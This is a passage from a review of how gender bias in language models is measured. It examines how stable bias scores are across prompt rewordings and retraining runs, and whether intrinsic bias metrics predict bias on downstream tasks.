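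Three rewordings are enough to refute the assumption for this model, since a single counterexample will do, but they establish very little else. The difference in mistakes between women and men had a standard deviation of 0.171 across the three. If they were a random sample of all possible wordings, the 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −0.40 to 0.45, so it would still be unclear whether the model makes more mistakes with women or with men. But the researchers chose the rewordings, so they are not a random sample, and all the results come from one type of model.

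Seshadri and colleagues tested more rewordings on other tasks. In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the result of a significance test for gender bias. Nine of these changed it from significant to not significant, which can happen after a small change in the score, and only one reversed the direction of a significant bias. Kurita's probability method, an intrinsic measure, was no more stable. The share of positive traits that RoBERTa associated more with men was 22% for the template "… is …", 67% for "… was …" and 6% for "… can be described as …".

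Neither group tested reworded versions of the STS-bias sentences. The STS-bias score averages over a few hundred sentences about different activities, so one odd wording should matter much less than in NLI-bias. But every sentence begins with the person, so rewriting them in the passive might shift the scores across the whole set.

### Training the same model again

Scores can also change when researchers retrain the model, even if the test sentences stay the same. The BERT Large that Webster and colleagues trained on gender-swapped text had an average STS-bias $r$ of 0.06, against 0.56 for the ordinary model. The standard deviation over five fine-tuning runs was 0.21, so a single run could easily have given −0.15 or 0.27. The average is more certain than any single run, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.20 to 0.32, well below 0.56. The five runs were almost equally accurate on ordinary STS-B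 pairs, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown how much their bias scores differed.

The results for the version with more dropout may include a failed run. Its task accuracy was 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.15, about what four normal runs at 0.89 and one failed run at 0.54 would give. If one run did fail, the published $r$ of 0.43 includes the bias score of a model that had barely learned to rate similarity.

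Those runs repeated only the fine-tuning. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining, which takes much more computation, in *The MultiBERTs*. They produced 25 copies of BERT Base that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text, and tested them on Winogender's pronoun task, which uses the same kind of correlation as STS-bias. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies, while accuracy stayed close to 63%. In the original STS-bias results, the six BERT and ALBERT models scored between 0.52 and 0.64. If STS-bias varies even half as much between copies as the pronoun test, those results can't show which design is less biased, because they come from one pretrained copy of each.

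NLI-bias scores also differ widely between nominally similar models. Dev measured an FN of 32.9% for a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, more than twice the 15.25% that Selvam and colleagues found for theirs. Model size or training settings may account for some of the difference.

Intrinsic measures have the same weakness. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained five copies each of BERT Base and BERT Large. Some SEAT tests gave effect sizes of opposite sign for copies of the same model. The Base copies preferred the stereotype in an average of 68.9% of the CrowS-Pairs items on religion, with a standard deviation of 8 points, although their accuracy on a sentiment task varied by only 0.3 points. (Noise of this kind also weakens any correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic scores.)

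Averaging scores over several runs helps. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies errors of reasoning rather than social bias, found that some scores were near zero for one random seed and much higher for another. But the averages over three seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model.

### What a diagnostic can still show

Some bias tests were never meant to rank models. Selvam and colleagues note that Winogender was introduced as a diagnostic, which, like SEAT, can detect bias but not rule it out. Rewording the sentences does little to undermine this use. If a model treats women and men differently in sentences where gender is irrelevant, it is biased in those sentences, even if other wordings don't reveal the bias. The active and passive templates of Seshadri and colleagues both showed a difference between the genders, but in opposite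 directions. Together, these results are evidence that gender affects the model's answers, but not that the model generally does worse with women.

This defence works for scores that compare the genders, but not for plain FN, which no number of templates can turn into a comparison.

Studies of newer models mostly support the distinction between detecting a bias and measuring its size. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) asked language models multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, using three prompt wordings. GPT-4.1-mini's English score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475, but every model's score stayed positive, meaning it leaned towards the stereotype. The models' ranking was less stable than the direction of their bias. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, though a software change between the runs may have contributed.

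The size of a bias measured inside a model can depend on wording in the same way. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) replaced template sentences with freer paraphrases and tested how well a simple classifier could separate demographic groups using the model's vectors. The classifier still separated them almost perfectly, but the measured distance between the groups fell by about half or more, including from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B.

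Rewording can also reverse the direction of the measured bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studied models that score chatbot answers during training. An alternative template reversed the sign of the stereotype score for two of five models, from 0.373 to −0.220 in one and from −0.173 to 0.025 in the other. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), however, generated three sets of phrasings for a hiring task and found the same direction each time for all nine concepts tested. The effects varied by only 0.64 percentage points on average. That experiment used one model and one method of generating phrasings, and the phrasings probably differed less than active and passive versions of a sentence do.

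### Reporting a range instead of a single number

To rank models, researchers need several templates, several training runs, and an interval that reflects the variation across both. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, covers the training runs. It samples 25 times with replacement from the 25 pretrained copies, draws 60 occupations the same way, and computes the average bias score. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on the particular copies and occupations.

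Ignoring either source of chance can make a difference look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of training BERT on gender-swapped text, which gave average correlations of 0.256 and 0.192. The $p$-value for the difference was 0.132 when they resampled both copies and occupations. It fell to 0.005 when they resampled only the copies, so treating the 60 occupations as fixed would have led a researcher to report a clear improvement.

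Templates can go into a statistical model too. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used six templates to measure how strongly masked language models associate traits with each gender. In simplified form, their model is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta g + u_t + v_w + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the association score of a sentence and $g$ is 0 or 1 for the two genders. The terms $u_t$ and $v_w$ let each template and trait word raise or lower the scores, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise, and $\beta$ is the bias. They also report how much of the variation gender explains. In a repeat of an earlier study of 104 nouns, the bias was statistically significant, but gender explained only 6% of the variation.

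The formula lets a template shift the scores of both genders together, but assumes that the difference between the genders is the same in every template. This is a problem for NLI-bias because the passive template reversed that difference. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta + b_t$, where $b_t$ varies by template, would allow the difference to vary, and the spread of $b_t$ would show how much the bias depends on wording. STS-bias already has enough templates to estimate this spread, but NLI-bias would need new ones.

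Researchers have moved faster on this question with chatbots. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tried nine prompt formats on 12 models and found that the rankings fluctuated. Many of those models answered at about the level of chance, so some of the fluctuation may have come from guessing. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested eight more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because chatbots can give different answers even to identical prompts, they also measured how often that happened. Across three equivalent wordings, 10.5% of the answers changed, compared with 6.3% across three identical prompts, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording would have occurred anyway. Wording moved each model's bias score by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking mostly stayed the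 same. Fine-tuned NLI models normally give the same output for the same input, so variation between identical prompts isn't a concern for the NLI-bias experiments.

Gan and colleagues also compared ways of distributing 200 responses per model among templates, using the average over 360 templates as the reference. Estimates from a single template differed from the reference by 10.63 points on average, compared with 1.86 when the responses were spread randomly over the templates. The templates also vary in task, tone and the model's role, so the larger error isn't due to wording alone. Still, the improvement required no extra responses, and a researcher could likewise spread the two million NLI-bias pairs over many templates.

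Some recent studies run such checks routinely. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, provide 54 prompt variations, generate 25 answers per prompt and report 95% intervals. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) removes one template at a time to see whether the result depends on it, and finds the direction of the effects largely stable.

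*Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which tests models for bias about places, cites Seshadri and colleagues and checks four rewordings of its prompt, partly because developers might have trained a model to look unbiased on the exact published wording. Neither of the two models tested showed less bias with that wording. However, when the rating scale was reversed, GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61%, so a bias score computed only from its answers would cover far fewer cases.

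## Do intrinsic scores predict scores on the similarity and entailment tests?

An intrinsic score can help in choosing an encoder only if encoders that score badly on it also tend to produce more biased systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this for word vectors, and Kaneko and colleagues later tested it for masked language models, using tasks that included STS-bias and NLI-bias. Both groups concluded that intrinsic scores do not reliably predict bias in applications. In the second study, however, one pair of scores, StereoSet and STS-bias, agreed fairly well. That study's design makes both its weak and its strong results less certain than they look.

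### Raising and lowering bias in word vectors

A correlation needs many data points, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues created them by making word vectors more or less biased in two ways. The first method changed the training text. To lower bias, they removed some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and to raise it they removed some that go against one. They never cut more than 5% of the text. The second method, Attract-Repel, adjusted the vectors after training. It moved "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to lower bias, and did the reverse to raise it. After each change, they computed the WEAT effect size, trained a system on the new vectors and measured the system's bias.

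One system worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference), and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Bias here meant a gap between groups in precision, the share of the system's detections that are correct, or in recall, the share of real cases that it finds. A hate speech detector with lower recall for tweets aimed at women, for example, lets more abuse of women through. The researchers describe these results:

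| Task and type of bias | Correlation between WEAT and bias on the task |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive with word2vec vectors, none with fastText vectors |
| English hate speech, gender | None for precision. For recall, moderate positive after moving the vectors and moderate negative after cutting the text |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Moderate negative for precision with fastText, otherwise none |
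| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Positive for recall with fastText after cutting the text, negative for precision with word2vec, otherwise none |

No correlation held across all conditions, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues urged researchers to measure bias in applications directly. They note that WEAT began as a way to show that word vectors contain human-like associations, and that researchers only later came to use it to predict harm, through what they call "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

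The title of their paper, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, overstates these results, since a few of the correlations were positive. Those few may not mean much, because the design has 32 combinations of task, word list, type of vector and type of gap, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant at the 5% level. The clearest positive result also failed to reappear when Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the coreference experiment with more sets of vectors. With word2vec and the original WEAT lists, the correlations were between −0.16 and 0.11, although they rose above 0.8 with word lists taken from the coreference test itself.

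For English hate speech, WEAT and the recall gap looked unrelated across all the data points, but one method of changing the bias gave a clear positive correlation and the other a clear negative one. Correlations in later studies may therefore also depend on how the researchers produced the models they compare.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the same disagreement in models such as BERT, arguing that extra layers and settings were unlikely to make the measures agree. In 2022, Cao and colleagues also found weak correlations in language models between intrinsic scores and scores on tests for toxicity, hate speech and sentiment. Neither study included the similarity or entailment test.

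### The direct test

Kaneko and colleagues started with seven masked language models: four versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of ALBERT. They made three debiased versions of each. One had extra training on gender-swapped text (CDA), one had extra training with more dropout, and one was trained to remove gender information from the word vectors in every layer. Including the originals, this gave them 28 models.

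The experiment used the StereoSet score, computed on StereoSet's sentences, and the CrowS-Pairs score and AULA, both computed on the sentences of CrowS-Pairs. All three scores come from word probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether tests based on cosines, such as SEAT, would predict bias on the tasks any better.

The tasks were STS-bias, NLI-bias and BiasBios, an occupation classification test that De-Arteaga and colleagues built in 2019. They searched web pages for lines beginning with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. A classifier reads a biography without its first sentence and predicts the person's job. In an example invented by Kaneko and colleagues, a nurse's biography continues, "She graduated from Lehigh University", and later mentions patient support. The pronoun stays in, so a classifier can use gender as a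 clue.

The bias score uses the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whose job the classifier predicts correctly. For occupation $o$, the gap is

$$\text{gap}_o = \text{TPR}_{o,\,\text{female}} - \text{TPR}_{o,\,\text{male}}$$

If the classifier recognises 90% of the female nurses but only 75% of the male ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. Software that used this classifier to find nurses would miss a larger share of the men than of the women. Unlike the other two tests, BiasBios uses text that people wrote about real careers, and it is easy to see how an error would hurt someone looking for work.

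Kaneko and colleagues average over the 28 occupations, and their description suggests that they take the absolute value only after averaging. In that case, a 15-point advantage for female nurses and a 15-point advantage for male surgeons would cancel out, and the model would look unbiased. The FN gap in NLI-bias has the same weakness.

The table gives the correlation (Kendall's τ) for each pairing, before and after fine-tuning on the task. A dagger marks the values that Kaneko and colleagues report as statistically significant.

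| Task | Intrinsic measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-bias | StereoSet score | 0.53† | 0.38† |
| STS-bias | CrowS-Pairs score | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| STS-bias | AULA | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| NLI-bias | StereoSet score | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| NLI-bias | CrowS-Pairs score | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| NLI-bias | AULA | 0.30† | 0.17 |
| BiasBios | StereoSet score | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| BiasBios | CrowS-Pairs score | −0.17 | −0.17 |
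| BiasBios | AULA | −0.20 | 0.11 |

The paper doesn't explain how a model can have a task score before fine-tuning. Most likely, the task scores in both columns come from fine-tuned models, and only the intrinsic scores differ. This fits Kaneko and colleagues' expectation that the correlations would rise after fine-tuning because the encoder would have absorbed some of the bias in the task's data. If so, the "before" column matters most to a developer, who has to choose an encoder before fine-tuning it.

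Only three of the nine correlations rose. All three for NLI-bias fell, and the largest in the table fell from 0.53 to 0.38. But the rises were bigger than most of the falls, and the average rose only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14. Kaneko and colleagues call the correlations weak and inconsistent, and advise against using intrinsic scores alone to decide whether a model is fit for use.

### What a τ of 0.53 means in practice

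Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both measures put the two in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose one measure ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on A and B, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

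The 28 models form 378 pairs. A τ of 0.53 means that the StereoSet and STS-bias scores rank about 289 of these pairs in the same order and 89 in the opposite order. Choosing the model with the better StereoSet score would therefore give the better model on STS-bias about three times in four. The same rule would work for 61% of pairs on NLI-bias and 49% on BiasBios, which is no better than chance.

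Values of τ also tend to be lower than Pearson correlations. If both measures follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.53 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.74, and 0.38 to about 0.56. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which compares intrinsic and extrinsic bias in newer language models, counts a significant Pearson correlation of at least 0.7 as strong and one between 0.4 and 0.7 as moderate. By that standard, the StereoSet score was a strong predictor of STS-bias before fine-tuning and a moderate one afterwards, though most of the other correlations in the table can fairly be called weak.

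### Seven families of models

For 28 independent models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if τ is further from zero than

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}} \approx 0.26 \qquad (n = 28)$$

The three values with daggers pass this threshold and the others don't. (Kaneko and colleagues name Fisher's exact test, which statisticians normally use for tables of counts, but the ordinary test for τ picks out the same three.)

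With nine pairings tested, the chance of at least one false positive would be 37% if no intrinsic score were related to the tasks and the tests were independent. A standard correction for multiple tests raises the correlation needed for significance to about 0.37. The correlation of 0.38 between the StereoSet score and STS-bias barely meets this threshold, and the correlation of 0.30 between AULA and NLI-bias does not.

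A more serious problem is that the 28 models are not independent. They form seven families, each with an original and three debiased versions that share most of what they learned in pretraining. Yadav found an extreme example of such dependence in an early version of the audit of recruitment encoders. It compared two models using the cosine for every pairing of a man's and a woman's biography within a profession, up to 290 million pairs. The test gave a $p$-value of practically 0 for a difference of only 0.0046. Each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so the test treated a few thousand people as hundreds of millions of separate observations. Yadav discarded the result and compared the averages for each profession instead.

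The dependence among 28 models is much weaker, but it has an effect in the same direction. If each family counted as a single model, τ would have to reach 0.71 to be significant, and no correlation in the table is close to that. The right threshold is between 0.26 and 0.71, depending on how similar the four members of a family are, so even the correlation of 0.53 is less secure than its dagger suggests. Resampling whole families would give an interval that accounts for this dependence.

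Mixing original and debiased models could also create a correlation by itself. Debiasing generally lowered all three intrinsic scores, and STS-bias was the only task measure it also lowered. In the extreme case, all 21 debiased models would score lower than all seven originals on both StereoSet and STS-bias. The 147 pairs of an original and a debiased model would then have the same order on both measures. If the two measures were unrelated in the other 231 pairs, τ would still be about 147/378, or 0.39, which is as high as the correlation after fine-tuning. Such a τ would show that debiasing changes both scores, but it would not help a developer choose between BERT and RoBERTa.

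This can't explain everything, because debiasing also lowered the CrowS-Pairs score, which still had a slightly negative correlation with STS-bias before fine-tuning. But the same mechanism could lower the correlation between intrinsic scores and NLI-bias, which tended to go up after debiasing while the intrinsic scores went down. The measures may therefore agree better among ordinary models than the table suggests. Separate correlations for the seven original models and for each kind of debiased model would help to settle this, although estimates from seven models would be very imprecise.

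### What weak correlations leave open

A correlation that isn't significant doesn't show that two measures are unrelated. Before fine-tuning, for example, the τ between the StereoSet score and NLI-bias is 0.22. Even if the 28 models were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from −0.04 to 0.48. That range includes both zero and a correlation almost as strong as the one between the StereoSet score and STS-bias.

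Noise in the scores lowers correlations too. If repeated measurements of the same models correlate at $\rho_x$ for one measure and $\rho_y$ for the other, the Pearson correlation that a researcher can expect to see is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \, \rho_y}$$

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a perfect relation between them would appear as a correlation of 0.5. Sellam and colleagues found large differences in bias between retrained copies of BERT Base, so reliability may well be low here. Kaneko and colleagues chose one fine-tuned version of each model by its performance on development data, and don't report how much the bias scores would vary with retraining. NLI-bias may be the least reliable, because models trained on MNLI may answer neutral too rarely for the FN gap to vary much.

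A developer who uses intrinsic scores to choose the less biased model will be right 61% of the time, so the scores are a poor guide whether the cause is noise or a real difference between the kinds of bias. The cause matters to researchers because averaging over more runs can reduce noise but would not remove a real difference.

STS-bias has the best result in the table, but its advantage over NLI-bias depends on one intrinsic score. The average correlation across the three scores was 0.23 for both tests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it was 0.21 for STS-bias and 0.14 for NLI-bias, a small difference given the uncertainty. Before fine-tuning, both the CrowS-Pairs score and AULA predicted NLI-bias slightly better than STS-bias.

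The StereoSet score was also the best predictor overall, with an average correlation of 0.24 before fine-tuning and 0.28 after. AULA averaged 0.11 and 0.14, and the CrowS-Pairs score averaged about zero. These results seem to count against Kaneko and Bollegala's argument for AULA, which they designed to avoid faults in the two older scores. However, the StereoSet score used different sentences from the other two, so the results aren't directly comparable. Running AULA on StereoSet's sentences would show whether the formula or the dataset made the difference.

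### Five models and the biographies

Delobelle and colleagues compared BiasBios with a wider range of intrinsic measures, including several that use cosines. They had only five models: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa Base, DistilBERT and a multilingual BERT. Their Pearson correlations with BiasBios were:

| Intrinsic measure | Correlation with BiasBios |
|---|---|
| Tan and Celis's version of SEAT, using the word's own vector | −0.80 |
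| SEAT | −0.74 |
| Lauscher and colleagues' version of SEAT, using early layers | −0.53 |
| Kurita's probability method | 0.47 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | −0.35 |

Some of these correlations are much further from zero than any Kaneko and colleagues found for BiasBios. Delobelle and colleagues advise against tests that use vectors, but they make an exception for Tan and Celis's measure because it has the largest correlation. Yet they report in their abstract "no tangible evidence" that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias.

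The negative signs are hard to interpret. Delobelle and colleagues say they are expected because BiasBios scores rise with bias. This is true only if intrinsic scores fall as bias rises, but a larger SEAT effect size normally means a stronger stereotype. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scales, encoders with stronger stereotypes had smaller gaps between women and men. A developer who chose the encoder with the lowest SEAT score would then tend to get the most biased classifier.

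Five models are also too few to support a strong conclusion. With five independent data points, a Pearson correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant, and none of these does. Delobelle and colleagues nevertheless mark values as small as 0.47 as significant, although a correlation of that size would need about 18 independent points. The three large negative correlations are not separate pieces of evidence either, because the three versions of SEAT correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.89.

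The two studies have only one pairing in common, the CrowS-Pairs score with BiasBios, and both found a small negative correlation that could easily be due to chance. Their results for the other measures don't conflict, because Kaneko and colleagues didn't test any version of SEAT. Neither study compared SEAT with STS-bias or NLI-bias.

### Results from newer models

Work on newer models has not settled the question. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier studies found weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning but stronger ones when researchers prompted a model or had it write summaries.

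*Bias after Prompting* measures a model's bias for each occupation inside and outside the task, rather than giving each model one score. It then correlates the two sets of measurements to test whether the model keeps the same pattern across occupations. The same could be done with STS-bias, which gives 60 signed gaps for every model. Correlating these gaps with intrinsic scores for the same 60 occupations would test the link within a single encoder, without needing dozens of related ones.

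Some newer intrinsic measures do better. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces BiasLens, which works on a model's internal representations. On two of Google's Gemma 2 models, it correlated positively with every measure of biased behaviour tested, and almost perfectly with one. It also correlated with SEAT at 0.79 and 0.73, but only over occupations that showed a significant bias, and leaving out those near zero tends to make a correlation look stronger.

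Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, studied social class instead of gender and found almost no link between status associations and decisions in eight recent models. Each model divided 100 probability points among schools or universities of different status for a person with a given Chilean surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status institutions 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, while GPT-5.4 Nano gave them only 6 more. The models then scored identical applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid under different surnames.

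Across the eight models, the correlation between the two kinds of bias was 0.20 ($p$ = 0.63). This is very weak evidence, as Abdullah X acknowledges, because a 95% interval for eight models runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The effect sizes are more informative. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. A model can thus have a very strong association that barely affects its decisions, at least when an application contains better evidence.

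## Why do the two kinds of measure disagree?

Noise and small samples account for some of the weak correlations, but the two scores may also concern different stereotypes or come from different kinds of text. The intrinsic score may miss information that a task layer can use, and a test's format may affect the score even when its content stays the same. Researchers have examined these possibilities by changing one part of the comparison and checking whether the correlation rises.

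### Do both scores concern the same bias?

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. They scored how each model treats particular groups, such as Muslims and Christians, and took the variance of those scores as the model's bias. (A variance has no direction, so two measures could agree about a model even if they disagreed about which religion it treats worst.)

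The study's main intrinsic measures were CEAT and Kurita's probability method, which both test whether a model links groups to unpleasant words. Two of the extrinsic tests fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments or hate speech. Two others rated the toxicity and sentiment of text the models wrote from BOLD, a set of prompts taken from Wikipedia. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73 and averaged about 0.01.

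Unpleasant words are not necessarily toxic, so Cao and colleagues reran CEAT with 20 toxic words, such as "idiot" and "pathetic", and 20 words typical of harmless comments, such as "thank" and "friend". The table gives CEAT's correlation with each task before and after the change.

| Task | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
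| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

In the three rows about toxicity, the average correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.39 and none of the nine values fell. The correlation with sentiment, which the original words suited better, fell for gender and race. This is roughly what would happen if mismatched stereotypes were hiding a real relation. Taking the toxic words from the same collection of comments as the first task might have created an artificial link, but the correlations with that task rose less on average than those with the other two.

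The other corrections made little difference. For stereotypes about race, Cao and colleagues compared StereoSet scores with the stereotypes in generated text. The correlation rose from −0.18 to 0.08 when both measures were restricted to the same four racial groups, and to 0.02 when the text was instead generated from StereoSet's own sentences. Only 12 of the models could be used in this comparison, so a correlation would have to reach 0.58 to be significant, and changes of this size could easily be due to chance. The near-zero results are still surprising, because the classifier that rated the generated text was trained partly on StereoSet.

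Some BOLD prompts about religion were already toxic or stereotyped, so Cao and colleagues filtered them out. The correlation between CEAT and sentiment rose from −0.42 to 0.11. They report that the correlation for StereoSet also rose, to 0.10, but they give the same value for the unfiltered prompts.

The experimental setup affects extrinsic scores. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its text more varied, the share of negative sentences about Islam rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. But they used only five prompts and didn't recompute the correlations between the two kinds of measure at the new setting, so this result doesn't establish that setup explains the disagreement.

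*Bias after Prompting* argues that such mismatches caused the conflicting findings of earlier studies, and gives Cao and colleagues' stereotype comparison as an example. Cao and colleagues computed their intrinsic score from the probabilities of StereoSet sentences and their extrinsic score by running a classifier on generated text. *Bias after Prompting* therefore uses the same formula for both kinds of bias.

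### Matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao made a similar objection to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study of word vectors. Some of the WEAT lists in that study concern school subjects, such as mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test, WinoBias, concerns jobs. WinoBias pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with the same sentence using "she". Its bias score is the difference between a system's performance on sentences that fit a stereotype and its performance on sentences that go against it.

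Katô and Miyao took the male and female occupations from WinoBias, added "he", "him", "she" and "her", and used these words as WEAT's lists. They then tested 45 sets of word vectors with different levels of bias. With these lists, WEAT's rank correlation with bias in coreference was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText vectors. No correlation had been significant with the original lists.

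The contrast is large, but matching the lists changed two things at once, because Katô and Miyao also used the lists to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken when they created the vectors. In the matched condition, they directly altered the link between WinoBias occupations and gender, on which both scores depend. In the other condition, they altered associations with careers, mathematics and science, which may have had little effect on how a system handles words like "physician" or "secretary". The high correlations are good evidence that biased vectors can cause biased coreference, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank vectors that different developers trained in the ordinary way.

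WEAT was also a poor measure of the absolute amount of bias. When the WEAT score was 0, the coreference system's performance still differed by about 0.1 between the two kinds of sentence. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT in place of the coreference test.

For hate speech, matching helped much less. The researchers chose words typical of each group's tweets and of hateful and harmless tweets, but the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. They suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. A detector has to classify the whole tweet, while WEAT measures only associations between words. Coreference in WinoBias is closer to WEAT, since the system has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations.

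Katô and Miyao conclude that there is little or no correlation for hate speech, but their results fit a weak relation slightly better. If vectors associate African American English with hate, a detector should wrongly flag more tweets in that dialect, which lowers precision, and miss fewer hateful ones, which raises recall. They worked out the expected signs of the correlations for precision and recall, for race and gender, and for both types of vector. They say the results don't match these expectations well, yet all eight correlations with the matched WEAT lists have the predicted sign. Because precision and recall usually move in opposite directions, this is more like four correct predictions than eight, and four would all be correct by chance about one time in 16.

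### Information that a task layer can use

WEAT and similar tests measure distances between chosen words, but a task layer can use any pattern in the vectors. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) therefore used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict gender from the vectors of a fixed encoder. If the probe succeeds easily, the vectors contain gender information in a form that a task layer could also use.

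A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a probe may simply memorise its training examples. Orgad and colleagues instead used a method that Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, which rewards probes that learn quickly. The probe trains on a small part of the data, predicts the gender labels in the next part, trains on that part as well, and continues. If it gives the true label a probability of $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A coin flip costs 1 bit, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. With $n$ labels, the score is

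$$\text{compression} = \frac{n}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_i}$$

If encoding 1,000 labels takes 250 bits, compression is 4. A value near 1 means the probe does no better than guessing, and higher values mean gender is easier to extract.

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the BiasBios biographies, using either the original training data or one of three modified versions. Oversampling repeats some biographies so that each occupation has equal numbers of women and men, subsampling removes some for the same purpose, and scrubbing deletes names and words such as "she". They measured bias as the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in its true positive rate between women and men. They then froze each encoder, trained a new final layer on the original data, and measured bias again.

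| Training data | Compression | Bias before retraining the layer | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling appears to reduce bias the most, from 0.76 to 0.32, but the bias returns to 0.70 when the final layer is replaced, so the encoder must have kept most of the gender information. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The compression measure was a warning sign, because subsampling lowered it only slightly. CEAT, by contrast, showed no significant difference between the four encoders.

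In another experiment, they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer on the subsampled biographies, which again reduced the bias, to 0.15. Any intrinsic measure of that encoder would give the same score whichever data the final layer was trained on. Two systems with the same encoder, and therefore the same intrinsic score, can thus differ in their bias on the task. A better intrinsic measure cannot remove this source of disagreement.

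Compression nevertheless predicted extrinsic bias better than CEAT did. For nine measures of bias in occupation prediction, compression reached a squared correlation ($R^2$) of at most 0.35 before retraining and 0.57 after, while CEAT never exceeded 0.08. In a second experiment, on coreference, compression reached 0.82 for the main bias score and CEAT reached 0.25.

These figures come from many training runs but only four versions of the data per task. Four independent points would need an $R^2$ of about 0.90 to be significant, so the significance of the results depends heavily on how similar runs on the same data are. The probes were also applied to encoders already trained on the task, whereas a developer choosing between encoders would have to take the measurement before that training.

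The probe also extracts different information in the two tasks. Most biographies state the person's gender through pronouns, and an encoder that preserves this information is not necessarily biased. A RoBERTa with random weights, which cannot have learned any stereotypes, had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the 4.12 of the ordinary fine-tuned model. In the coreference experiment, the researchers hid the pronouns and had the probe predict which gender people stereotypically associate with an occupation. This is much closer to what STS-bias and NLI-bias test, and compression predicted task bias best in this experiment.

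### Measuring both scores on the same text

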